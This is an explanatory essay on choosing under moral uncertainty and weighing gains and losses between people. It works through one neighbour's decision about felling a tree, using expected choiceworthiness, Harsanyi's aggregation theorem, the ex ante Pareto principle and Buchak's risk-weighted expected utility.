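One rule is for Ana to follow the view in which she has most credence. That is the view about Ben's wishes, which favours felling by 40, so she should fell the tree. Under this rule, the 90 at stake if she is wrong makes no difference. The rule's results also depend on how we count views, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Ana's 0.6 might be split equally among three theories, about Ben's present wishes, his informed wishes and his wishes over a lifetime. Each would have a credence of 0.2, so the view about health, at 0.4, would have the most and she should leave the tree, although none of her opinions about Ben has changed. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended the rule in 2014 but gave it up in 2022, because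 following it can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every view the agent takes seriously.

Another rule is to choose the option most likely to be right. If all three theories about wishes favour felling, the chance that felling is right remains 0.6, however Ana divides them. But this rule also ignores the stakes, and its comparisons between pairs of options can form a cycle. Suppose Ana could also prune the tree, and gives equal credence to three views. From best to worst, the first ranks the options leave, prune, fell; the second prune, fell, leave; and the third fell, leave, prune. Leaving is then probably better than pruning, pruning than felling, and felling than leaving, each with a probability of two thirds.

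The remaining rule extends expected value to moral doubt. The choiceworthiness of an option on a given view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is true. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the formula:

EC(option) = P(T₁)c₁ + P(T₂)c₂ + … + P(Tₙ)cₙ

Each P(T) is the agent's credence in a moral view, and each c is the option's choiceworthiness on that view. Felling scores 0.6×40 − 0.4×90 = −12 and leaving the tree scores 0, so Ana should leave it. Felling would score higher only if her credence in the view about wishes were more than about 0.69.

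*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) supports this approach with a moral version of the doctor's dilemma. Susan has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving the man the whole vial would cure him completely, which is worth 100 on either view (MacAskill's table shows 0 on the second view, apparently by mistake). Splitting the drug is worth 99 on the first view and 199 on the second, and giving it all to the chimpanzees is worth 0 and 200. Splitting the drug is not the best choice on either view, but it is only one point short of the best on each, and doing anything else seems reckless.

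Pruning could play the same role for Ana. Suppose its total is +30 if Ben's wishes matter and −9 if his health does. Its expected choiceworthiness is then 0.6×30 − 0.4×9 = 14.4, which is higher than for felling the tree or leaving it alone, although it is not the best option on either view.

### Comparing stakes across moral views

The −12 depends on the two views sharing a scale. But the unit of each view's numbers is arbitrary, as it is for a person's utilities, so neither view determines how a unit of health compares with a unit of satisfied wishes. If Ana halved every number on the health view, felling the tree would total −45 on that view. The expected choiceworthiness of felling would then be 0.6×40 − 0.4×45 = +6, so she should fell the tree.

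Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, shows how much the choice of scale can affect the result. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion x, while average happiness would fall by x/2. If we put those figures straight into the formula, it favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916 per cent sure that the average is what matters. We could multiply the average by some large number to compensate, but neither theory determines which number to use. Hedden thinks comparisons between people are easier to calibrate because people share a biology.

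Some philosophers look for something the views agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is someone who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does. She can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same whether or not beauty has value, and measure beauty against it. Ana might try this with a broken leg, which Ben does not want and is bad for his health. But flu would also qualify, and it might give a different exchange rate between the views. Other philosophers propose that all moral views place actions on one universal scale of choiceworthiness. Critics doubt that rival theories use such a scale. They also ask what evidence could favour one of two theories that rank every option the same way and differ only in the numbers they assign.

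Other proposals aim to give each view influence in proportion to its credence. Ted Lockhart suggested in 2000 that, in every choice, the gap between the best and worst available options should be the same size on every view. If Ana can only fell or leave the tree, the better option on each view scores 1 and the other scores 0. Weighted by credence, felling scores 0.6 and leaving 0.4, so Lockhart's proposal gives the same answer as choosing the option most likely to be right.

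It also lets irrelevant options affect the result. Suppose Ana could build a high fence that would total −360 on the view about wishes and 0 on the view about health. She doesn't intend to build it, but it widens the range on the first view to between −360 and +40, so leaving the tree scores 0.9 and felling it scores 1. On the second view, leaving scores 1 and felling 0. Leaving now wins by 0.94 to 0.6, because including the fence reduces the difference between felling and leaving on the first view to 0.1.

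Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed in 2020 to equalise variance instead. Variance measures how widely a view's values are spread around their average. They would calculate it over all possible options, so adding a fence to Ana's list would not affect it. To equalise it, we divide each view's numbers by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If the standard deviation is 100 for both views, felling scores 0.6×0.4 − 0.4×0.9 = −0.12, and Ana should leave the tree. If it is 100 for wishes and 300 for health, felling scores 0.6×0.4 − 0.4×0.3 = +0.12, and she should fell it.

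The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this method can handle at least some theories with no upper or lower limit on value, which a fixed range over all possible options cannot. But there are infinitely many possible options, and to calculate a variance, we have to decide how much weight each one gets. There may be no principled way to do so, which would leave Ana with an arbitrary choice of weights instead of units.

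Some moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, forbid acts without assigning a number to how wrong they are. If each view at least ranks the options, we can combine the rankings with a voting method. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) favour the Borda method in *Moral Uncertainty*, in which an option earns a point for each option ranked below it. Weighting each view's points by Ana's credence in that view gives felling 1.2, pruning 1.0 and leaving 0.8. Felling wins here because rankings leave out how harmful it would be on the health view.

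Makins suggests that Ana ask how much she would want an option if she supposed a moral view were true, rather than how much value the view gives the option. Her answers all measure the strength of her own desires, so she doesn't need to convert units of health into units of satisfied wishes. She can also answer for a view that consists only of commands. In reply to doubts about comparing desires across suppositions, Makins points out that we do it all the time. For example, someone may want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

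The drawback is that the answer depends on how much Ana cares about morality. Makins intends the rule to describe how people can rationally pursue their own ends, and it lets them give their own interests whatever weight they like. If Ana cared little about Ben's health, even supposing that it was what mattered, following the rule could mean felling the tree. Her choice may be consistent, but that does not show that she ought to make it.

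### Does moral doubt matter at all?

Ana would avoid these difficulties if her doubts about basic moral principles did not affect what she ought to do. Weatherson, Harman and Hedden argue that they don't. They agree that she should take account of factual uncertainty, such as whether the fumes will reach Ben's bedroom. But they hold that if his wishes are what actually matters, her 0.4 credence in the other view gives her no reason to leave the tree. If his health is what matters, she should leave it, even if she is almost sure that his wishes count for more.

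Weatherson argues from cases about a person's own welfare. In one, a man is almost certain, correctly, that welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, but a colleague has made him wonder whether appreciating beauty is also part of it. He does not enjoy paintings and has nothing more to learn from them. Weatherson thinks it perfectly rational for him to walk past a gallery on his way home. His only reason to go in would be a desire for welfare "whatever that may be", which Weatherson finds perverse. In Weatherson's view, sensible people want health and friends, and good people want to help a drowning child, without acting from a general wish to do whatever turns out to be right.

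This argument fits the man at the gallery better than it fits Ana. He has no interest in paintings, so he could go inside only out of an abstract concern for his own welfare. Ana may already care both that Ben gets what he wants and that he stays well. She is unsure how much each matters, and she can act on that uncertainty out of ordinary concern for him.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that if people ought to act on their moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a false moral view does as he ought when he follows it, and we cannot blame him. Yet she thinks we should blame a Mafia member who kills innocent people out of a sincere belief that loyalty requires it. A woman who poisons her husband with what she has every reason to think is medicine is different because, unlike the killer, she does not know what she is doing.

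Harman also compares two people who are each 90 per cent sure that they are morally required to do something and 10 per cent sure that it would be gravely wrong. A police officer has promised to practise her shooting, but there may be a cleaner behind the targets. A father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, but he has heard a speaker say that women should not drive and has begun to wonder whether this is true. The officer should not shoot, but the father should keep his promise, and his daughter could fairly resent him if he did not. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would require him to refuse if teaching her were wrong enough on the speaker's view.

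The father's case is a serious problem for that rule, because a repugnant view can determine the choice if it implies enormous stakes. Defenders can reply that he should have far less than 10 per cent credence in the speaker's view, but even a small credence can decide the matter if the implied stakes are large enough. They can also question the link with blame, since a person might act reasonably in light of his beliefs and still deserve blame for what those beliefs show about him.

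Hedden adds, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, that some facts are impossible to find out, whereas moral truths are accessible in principle, but this is little help to someone who has to decide soon. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that thoughtful people disagree about ethics and that people are generally overconfident. They cite research in which people who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The questions were factual, because nobody can check moral answers in the same way, but it would be surprising if people were much better judges of ethics. MacAskill and his co-authors conclude that we need rules for acting when we might be wrong. Harman agrees that ethics is hard, but argues that careful thought does not excuse people who reach terrible conclusions.

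A case from MacAskill supports the need for such rules. Jane can order foie gras or risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably does not matter, but she is not sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it does not, so it seems clear that she ought to choose the risotto. Weatherson would have to say that she has no reason to prefer the risotto if animal welfare does not matter.

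The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a further objection by Abelard Podgorski, about cases where an agent's factual beliefs depend on her moral ones. Imagine a prankster who knows what welfare consists in and has packed a parcel that is sure to be bad for Ben. If wishes are what matters, it contains something Ben mildly dislikes (−1). If health is what matters, it contains cigarettes, which he wants (+10) but which harm him (−10). Ana knows all this but is unsure what matters, with a credence of 0.6 in wishes and 0.4 in health. Suppose wishes are in fact what matters. If she ignores her moral doubt, she values both possible parcels by Ben's wishes and gets 0.6×(−1) + 0.4×10 = +3.4, so she should hand over a parcel that she knows is bad for him.

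Weatherson also objects that the doubt never stops. If Ana must allow for uncertainty about welfare, it seems she must also allow for uncertainty about whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness, and then about how to handle that uncertainty. Andrew Sepielli replies that accounting for some of her doubts may still be better than accounting for none. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the competing rules eventually agree on the best option as one moves up these levels of uncertainty.

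Both sides accept that other people's moral opinions can be evidence about the facts. In one of Harman's examples, a woman can press a button but doesn't know what it does. An adviser whose values she shares tells her there is a 10 per cent chance that pressing it is gravely wrong. She should not press it, because the warning suggests the button might kill or injure someone. If a sensible neighbour tells Ana it would be wrong to fell the tree, she should first ask what he knows about Ben.

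## How should possible gains and losses to different people be weighed?

When Ana first worked out whether to fell the tree, she added her gain of 30 to Ben's expected loss of 14 and got +16. She could have combined the figures in other ways, for example by giving extra weight to whoever would end up worse off. Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding, but it does not establish how many of Ana's units one of Ben's is worth, and it relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, which some philosophers reject. From here on, Ben again wants what is good for him, so his utility measures both his preferences and his welfare.

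### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a ranking of prospects from a social standpoint must relate to the rankings of the individuals concerned. He wrote about what people prefer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate his theorem in terms of what is good for people. It has three premises:

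1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last premise is the ex ante Pareto principle. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome.

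There are four axioms. Completeness means that any two prospects can be compared. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which of them is better. Continuity rules out an outcome so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else.

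From these premises it follows that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

We can see why with two people. Suppose a relative might give Ana a greenhouse, worth g to her, and Ben a porch, worth p to him. What they have now counts as 0. Compare two ways of using a coin. In one, they both get their presents on heads and neither does on tails. In the other, Ana gets the greenhouse on heads and Ben gets the porch on tails. Each of them has an even chance of a present either way, so by the ex ante Pareto principle the two coin tosses are equally good. If V(x, y) is the overall value when Ana gets x and Ben gets y, then

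½V(g, p) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(g, 0) + ½V(0, p)

Since V(0, 0) is 0, the value of both presents together is the value of Ana's alone plus the value of Ben's alone.

When only Ana is affected, the overall value V(g, 0) is proportional to her utility. Suppose the greenhouse is worth half as much to her as a studio would be. It is then as good for her as an even chance of the studio. Ben is unaffected, so the principle implies that the greenhouse also has half the overall value of the studio. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so V(g, p) = w₁g + w₂p.

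This proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur alongside any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless, because an ethical theory should also cover cases that are merely possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theorem covers only a fixed group of people, so we cannot use it to compare populations of different sizes.

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise about the overall ranking in 1967. Suppose a present would be worth the same to Ana and Ben, but only one of them can have it. With equal weights, giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, and the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is no better than either. Many people think the coin toss is better because it is fairer. A defender of the premise can reply that this describes the outcomes too crudely, because "Ben went without, but had an even chance"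 may be a better outcome than "Ben went without and never had a chance". The theorem then survives, but the fairness of the procedure now counts as part of what happens to Ben.

### Is a sum of utilities a sum of welfare?

Classical utilitarians held that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown this, because his utilities come from rankings of gambles and need not be proportional to amounts of welfare.

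For example, utility might be the square root of welfare. If two people each have 5 units of welfare, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the sum is about 3.2. The equal outcome therefore has more total utility, although total welfare is 10 in both cases. Ranking outcomes by this total is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The same square root would make it better for a person to have 5 units for certain than to have an even chance of 10 or none. Harsanyi's theorem thus links caution about risks within one life to concern about inequality between lives.

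Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether amounts of welfare had any exact meaning before decision theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with an analogy they credit to her. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by which one fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side or to the volume. If "twice as much welfare" is similarly vague, Harsanyi may make it precise by using the numbers that represent preferences between gambles.

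The dispute affects how Ana should read her table. Ben's 20 and −80 already include any caution he has about risk if they come from his attitude to gambles, but not if they are amounts of welfare. A later section covers what to do when people differ in their caution.

### The weights

Even if Harsanyi's argument succeeds, it doesn't determine how much weight each person's gains and losses should get. Greaves accepts that, without a way to compare units of utility between people, the theorem supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

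Let k be the number of Ana's units that one of Ben's is worth. The expected total for felling the tree, in Ana's units, is then 30 − 14k. The earlier figure of +16 assumed that k was 1. Felling is better if k is below about 2.14, so Ana can often decide with only a rough idea of k.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem presupposes comparisons between people or produces them. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfies his premises must act as if she compared people's utilities, even if she lacks the facts to do so objectively. He likened this to probability, since a rational person who knows too little about a hypothesis must still act as if she gave it some probability. If Ana satisfies these premises and fells the tree, she acts as if k were at most 2.14, even if she has never thought about k.

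Ana can narrow the weights further with a principle of impartiality. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Together with the theorem, this implies that the same function from welfare to utility applies to everyone. But she can apply the principle only if she can tell when she and Ben are at the same level of welfare, which is already an interpersonal comparison.

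### The impartial observer

Harsanyi gave a second argument for summing utilities. It concerns an observer who will wake up tomorrow as either Ana or Ben, with an even chance of each, and will have that person's house and tastes. If she is rational, she will choose the option with the highest expected utility, and Harsanyi proposed that her choice is the morally better one. With k at 1, felling has an expected utility of 0.5×30 − 0.5×14 = 8 for her, half the total of 16. Averages and totals rank options the same way when the number of people is fixed.

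The condition about tastes keeps the observer from projecting her own tastes onto other people. But she still has to compare being Ana on a good day with being Ben on a good day, and her comparison determines how much weight each person's gains and losses get. Observers who compared the two differently would recommend different things.

John Rawls also used an ignorant observer but reached another conclusion. His observer may not use probabilities and must choose the option whose worst position is best. Under this rule, she leaves the tree standing, because felling it could put Ben at −80. *A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) shows that maximising the sum and maximising the lowest position satisfy the same four basic axioms but differ in how they combine two possible situations. Maximising the sum corresponds to averaging each person's utilities across the situations,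 while Rawls's rule corresponds to taking each person's lower utility.

Critics raise a deeper objection to the device itself, that it neglects the separateness of persons. The observer weighs a chance of Ana's gain against a chance of Ben's loss as if both would happen in a single life, but Ana gets the whole gain and Ben bears the whole loss. These critics say that Ana needs a justification she could offer to Ben in particular.

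### Evidence for an exchange rate

Many economists reject comparisons between people's utilities because people's choices cannot show how their utilities compare. Harsanyi agreed that choices alone are not enough to make these comparisons, even when two people rank every gamble the same way.

He relied on inductive reasoning instead. If two people do not differ in anything we can observe, we have no reason to suppose that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same circumstances. If they do differ, but we have no evidence that the difference affects their capacity for satisfaction, the presumption that they are equal still holds, though less strongly. For instance, Ana and Ben work different hours, but she should not assume that either feels more than the other unless there is some reason to connect working hours with how deeply people feel things.

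In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people by using the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive as the unit, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Suppose brighter rooms would make Ben happier by ten such steps and Ana by five. If every step counts the same, his gain is twice hers. But someone who perceives finer differences would then count as gaining more from the same improvement, and we might doubt that a small step for a sensitive person is worth as much as a small step for anyone else.

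Health economists have weighed benefits to different people by asking how many cures of one condition are as good as one cure of another. If curing ten people of a mild condition is as good as curing one person of a grave one, each mild case counts for a tenth as much as the grave one. This method gives definite figures, but it assumes that benefits to different people add up, so it cannot support Harsanyi's conclusion that they do.

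### When the exchange rate is unknown

Ana may be left with several possible rates for converting Ben's units into hers. Suppose felling the tree would certainly give her 30 units on her scale and take 30 from Ben on his. She thinks one of Ben's units is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 2 of hers.

| One of Ben's units is worth | Total in Ana's units | Total in Ben's units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 of Ana's | 30 − 15 = +15 | 60 − 30 = +30 |
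| 2 of Ana's | 30 − 60 = −30 | 15 − 30 = −15 |
| Average | −7.5 | +7.5 |

She should leave the tree if she works in her own units, but fell it if she works in Ben's. Yet the facts and probabilities are the same in both cases, and changing the unit should matter no more than changing from metres to feet.

*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* compares problems of this kind with an older puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and you hold one without knowing which. If yours contains C, the other seems equally likely to contain ½C or 2C, which averages 1.25C, so it seems you should swap. But you could say the same if you held the other envelope. If the amounts are £10 and £20, C is £20 when the other envelope contains half as much and £10 when it contains twice as much, so averaging ½C and 2C wrongly treats C as a single amount.

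Ana's two calculations conflict for a similar reason. Let a be the size of her unit and b the size of Ben's, both on some common scale. The expected total is

30 × (average of a) − 30 × (average of b)

Her beliefs are only about the ratio of b to a, which does not determine the average of either. If she works in her own units, she fixes a at 1 and treats only b as uncertain, so b averages 1.25. If she works in Ben's units, she fixes b at 1 instead, so all the uncertainty falls on a, which averages 1.25.

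If Ana and Ben each use their own units, each will favour the other's interests, even though they agree on the possible exchange rates and how likely each one is. Ben, for example, would conclude that the tree should come down. Ana might defend using her units because she knows from experience how much a bright kitchen means to her and is unsure only about Ben, but Ben could defend using his in the same way.

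Where possible, it is better to estimate both units against an independent standard. If Ana has no reason to think that either of them feels things more intensely, she might suppose that the sizes of their units are equally likely to be 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. Both then average 1.5, and felling the tree has an expected total of 0. Evidence about either of them could make that total positive or negative. But Ana needs a common scale on which "1" and "2" mean something, and looking for one brings back all the difficulties of comparing people.

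She could avoid the asymmetry by using the geometric mean of the rates, √(0.5×2) = 1. This again gives a total of 0 whichever unit she uses. But if she gave even a 1 per cent probability to Ben's units being worth nothing, the mean would be zero and she would ignore him completely, which is absurd. That possibility is realistic for a snail, though not for a neighbour.

Another proposal is to stretch or shrink everyone's scale so that the distance from the worst possible outcome to the best is the same for each person. If Ben's scale runs over 200 units and Ana's over 100, one of his units counts half as much as one of hers, and felling totals +15. This replaces the unknown rate with an assumed one. A person whose feelings hardly vary would get as much weight as someone capable of great joy and agony, even if we had good evidence of the difference.

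On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik discusses whether small-brained animals count as much as large-brained ones. If we hold the value of large brains fixed and allow some chance that small ones count equally, small-brained animals dominate the calculation because there are so many of them. But we can also argue that more is at stake if large brains matter far more than small ones. He thinks this conflict has no solution when the doubt is moral, because it then depends on how to compare different moral views. Ana's doubt is easier to handle if it is about how strongly Ben feels, since there may be a fact about that.

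The choice of unit does not always affect the decision. With the rates of 0.5 and 2, the two units lead to different choices only if Ben's expected loss is between 24 and 37.5 on his own scale. In the original tree example, the loss is 14, so felling the tree is better in either unit. After Ana sees Ben plant the shrub, the loss is about 46, so leaving the tree is better in either unit.

### Unanimous interests and conflicting beliefs

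The ex ante Pareto principle does not yet apply to the tree, because felling it improves Ana's prospect and worsens Ben's. Suppose she offers him a payment worth 20 to him and costing her 20, with k at 1. Her gain falls to 10. Ben now ends up at +40 if he enjoys the light (probability 0.5), +20 if it makes no difference to him (0.2) and −60 if he misses the shade (0.3), so his expected loss of 14 becomes an expected gain of 6. Felling the tree with this payment improves both their prospects, so the principle favours the deal, even though Ben may still end up much worse off.

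The case for the principle is that ethics should be about what is good for people. If an option gives every person a better prospect, it is hard to say for whose sake anyone should reject it. This reasoning is strongest when everyone has the same information.

People can also agree on an action because they disagree about the facts. Suppose that felling a large tree would brighten both houses but expose one of them to the winter wind. The sheltered household would gain 40 overall and the exposed one would lose 60. Ana is 80 per cent sure that the wind will hit Ben's house, and Ben is 80 per cent sure that it will hit hers. Each expects to gain 0.8×40 − 0.2×60 = 20, so both want the tree down. But together they will lose 20, whichever of them is right.

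The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Greaves reports that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont based an objection on it. They argued that people have authority over their own tastes, so a decision-maker should defer to what they want, but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. A council officer deciding about the tree can accept that light is worth a great deal to Ana and still ignore her opinion about the wind.

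In a related result, Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that no rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must always recommend at least one option, treat everyone alike, and follow unanimous preferences. And if it recommends an option in each of two possible situations, it must also recommend that option when people are unsure which situation they are in, whatever each person believes.

The wind example shows why. A rule that treats Ana and Ben alike must require the same choice whichever house the wind hits. If it requires leaving the tree in both cases, it must also do so when they are unsure which house will be hit. But both would prefer to fell the tree, because each expects to gain from it. If the rule requires felling in both cases, we can suppose instead that each is 80 per cent sure of being the one exposed. Both would then want to keep the tree, but the rule would still require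 felling it.

We can avoid the problem by applying the ex ante Pareto principle with a single set of probabilities, those the decision-maker has reason to accept. If p is the probability that the wind hits Ana's house, Ana's expected gain from felling is 40 − 100p and Ben's is 100p − 60. These cannot both be positive, so the principle no longer favours felling. Harsanyi's theorem needs only this restricted version. However, the officer may now overrule two people who both want the same thing, so her estimate of the wind risk needs to be accurate.

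### Deciding as one would with full information

Some critics are not satisfied even when people share the same probabilities. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines. The safe medicine will leave both children considerably impaired (a utility of 0.8). The risky medicine will leave one child with excellent sight (1) and the other severely impaired (0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one with excellent sight.

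Each child's expected utility is 0.825 with the risky medicine and 0.8 with the safe one, so the ex ante Pareto principle implies that Teresa should choose the risky medicine. But suppose she cares about equality. If she knew which child would do better on the risky medicine, she would choose the safe one for the other child's sake. She therefore knows that she would choose the safe medicine if she had full information, whether the lucky child is Adam or Bill, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

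They reject the reply that Teresa could justify the risky medicine to each child's guardian. The guardians would agree only because they do not know what will happen. If they did know, one of them would object, and Teresa is trying to serve the children's real interests.

This argument works only if equality is worth a loss in total utility. The risky medicine yields 1.65 in total and the safe one 1.6, so a utilitarian with full information would choose the risky medicine in both cases, in agreement with the ex ante Pareto principle. Someone who thinks that an even chance makes an unequal result less bad might also choose it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this by counting each child's lost chance as part of the outcome.

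Their principle also leaves many choices unsettled. In Ana's deal with the payment, an egalitarian with full information would cut down the tree if Ben would enjoy the light, and might well leave it if he would end up at −60. Since Ana cannot tell which such an egalitarian would do, the argument gives her no reason to reject the deal.

Anna Mahtani argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) that a different problem arises because a person's prospects can depend on how we identify that person. Adam and Bill each do better in expectation with the risky medicine. But one of them is "the child who would come off worse with the risky medicine", and under that description he is certain to get 0.65 instead of 0.8. Defenders of the principle therefore have to say which descriptions count. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that almost every policy choice allows many rival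 ways of identifying the same people, even though names seem a natural choice.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument to a United States task force's 2009 recommendation against routine breast-cancer screening for women in their forties. The task force judged that the expected burdens slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, although screening would have helped some of those who would otherwise die early. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one patient should not advise her to do something worse for her in expectation. But they think public officials also have a duty to those who will end up worst off, and might reasonably move money from other services to make screening less burdensome.

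### Hare's defence of the principle

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that we should do what is best in expectation for everyone. His argument starts with dealings between two people, where it is fine for one to act in the other's expected interests. Many such dealings can together make up a dealing with a group, so it should also be fine to act in the expected interests of everyone in the group.

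If Adam were Teresa's only patient, she could reasonably give him the risky medicine, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't object to that. The same is true of Bill. If she gives it to Adam on Monday and to Bill on Tuesday, and it will work fully for only one of them, she has done the same thing as she would have done by treating them together.

An egalitarian can reply that acts that are fine separately may be wrong together. For example, you may promise your Saturday to either of two friends, but not to both. Once Adam has had the risky medicine, giving it to Bill guarantees that one child will be worse off than the other.

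But the comparison with promises is imperfect, because someone who promises the same Saturday to two people cannot keep both promises, whereas Teresa can do what is best in expectation for both children. The egalitarian position also becomes harder to accept as the number of patients grows. Suppose a doctor treats a thousand strangers, and a risky medicine gives each an independent even chance of a utility of 1 or 0.65. If she uses it, she can be almost sure that about half of them will end up severely impaired. If she would sacrifice total utility to avoid that, she must give them all the safe medicine, although each would do better in expectation with the risky one. She would have to tell each patient that she passed over the better treatment for them because of how other patients were likely to fare.

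## Whose attitude to risk should guide a choice made for others?

So far Ana has multiplied each of Ben's possible gains and losses by its probability. This method counts a 0.3 chance of losing 80 as being as bad for him as a certain loss of 24. Ben might accept every figure in her table and still object that she gives the bad case too little weight. If she would take the risk in his place and he would not, she has to decide whose attitude to risk to use.

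### Why equally rational people can differ

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) imagines a patient with a life-threatening condition who values each remaining year of life equally. With Treatment 1, she will certainly lose 2 years. With Treatment 2, she has a 10 per cent chance of losing 18 years and otherwise loses none. The expected loss from Treatment 2 is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it. A patient who would rather give up 2 years than risk losing 18 would choose Treatment 1. Both choices seem rational, and a growing number of decision theorists think they are.

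People can disagree about how much risk to take even when they agree about everything else. Pettigrew (2021), in *What we together risk*, describes two hikers who agree on how good each possible result of walking on would be, and on the chances that they get hurt or that the mist clears. One still wants to turn back and the other wants to continue.

Expected utility theory can fit the cautious patient's choice only if losing 18 years is more than ten times as bad for her as losing 2. But she values every year equally, so it is only nine times as bad. We could change her utilities to fit her choice, but then they would no longer measure how much she values the years. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps the utilities unchanged and adds a risk function, which represents how far a person will trade value in worse outcomes against value in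 better ones.

Buchak argues that once we know how much someone values each outcome and how likely it is, we still have to combine these into a value for the whole gamble. Averaging is one way, but she sees no special reason to prefer it. One person may care more about prudence, which keeps the worst case from being too bad, and another about venturesomeness, which makes the best case as good as possible. She also thinks an attitude to risk can be consistent but unreasonable, as we would say of someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident.

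To hold this view, Buchak has to give up the independence axiom, which Harsanyi's theorem depends on. Readers who find that axiom compelling will want to keep expected utility theory and treat the patient's caution as either a fact about her utilities or a mistake.

### Ben's prospect with more weight on the bad case

To use Buchak's theory, we list the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of an option is

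REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

We start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that much. For each better outcome, we add the gain in utility over the next-worse one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. The risk function r must never decrease as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a gain that is less than certain gets less weight than its probability, so the person is cautious.

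Suppose Ben's risk function is r(p) = p².

| Step | Chance of getting at least this far | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben loses 80 at worst | 1 | 1 | −80 |
| 80 better, if he is at least unaffected | 0.7 | 0.49 | +39.2 |
| 20 better again, if he enjoys the light | 0.5 | 0.25 | +5 |
| Sum | | | −35.8 |

Felling the tree is worth −35.8 to him instead of −14. Adding Ana's gain of 30 gives a total of −5.8, so she should leave the tree standing. If Ben were more willing to take risks, with the risk function r(p) = √p, felling the tree would be worth about +1 to him and the total would be about +31. Ana's decision can therefore depend on Ben's attitude to risk even if she is sure of all the other figures.

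Adding −35.8 to 30 assumes that the value of the prospect to Ben, adjusted for his caution, can be summed with Ana's gain. We could instead total their gains and losses in each case (−50, +30 and +50) and apply the risk function to those totals. Here that also gives −5.8, because Ana gains 30 whatever happens, but the two methods can give different results when both people face risk.

The calculation also requires Ben's 20 and −80 to be amounts of value. If they already reflected his attitude to gambles, Ana would be counting his caution twice.

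### Permission, requirement or deference

Thoma distinguishes three positions on which attitude to risk Ana should use when choosing for Ben. The first allows her to use any reasonable attitude, including her own. The second requires a particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, regardless of her own or Ben's. The third requires her to defer to Ben's attitude if she knows it, and otherwise to her best guess after taking reasonable steps to find out.

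Some common methods favour one of these positions. Health economists often measure how much people value different states of health without asking about risk, and then maximise the expected total. This imposes risk neutrality on patients, including some who would have preferred a safer treatment.

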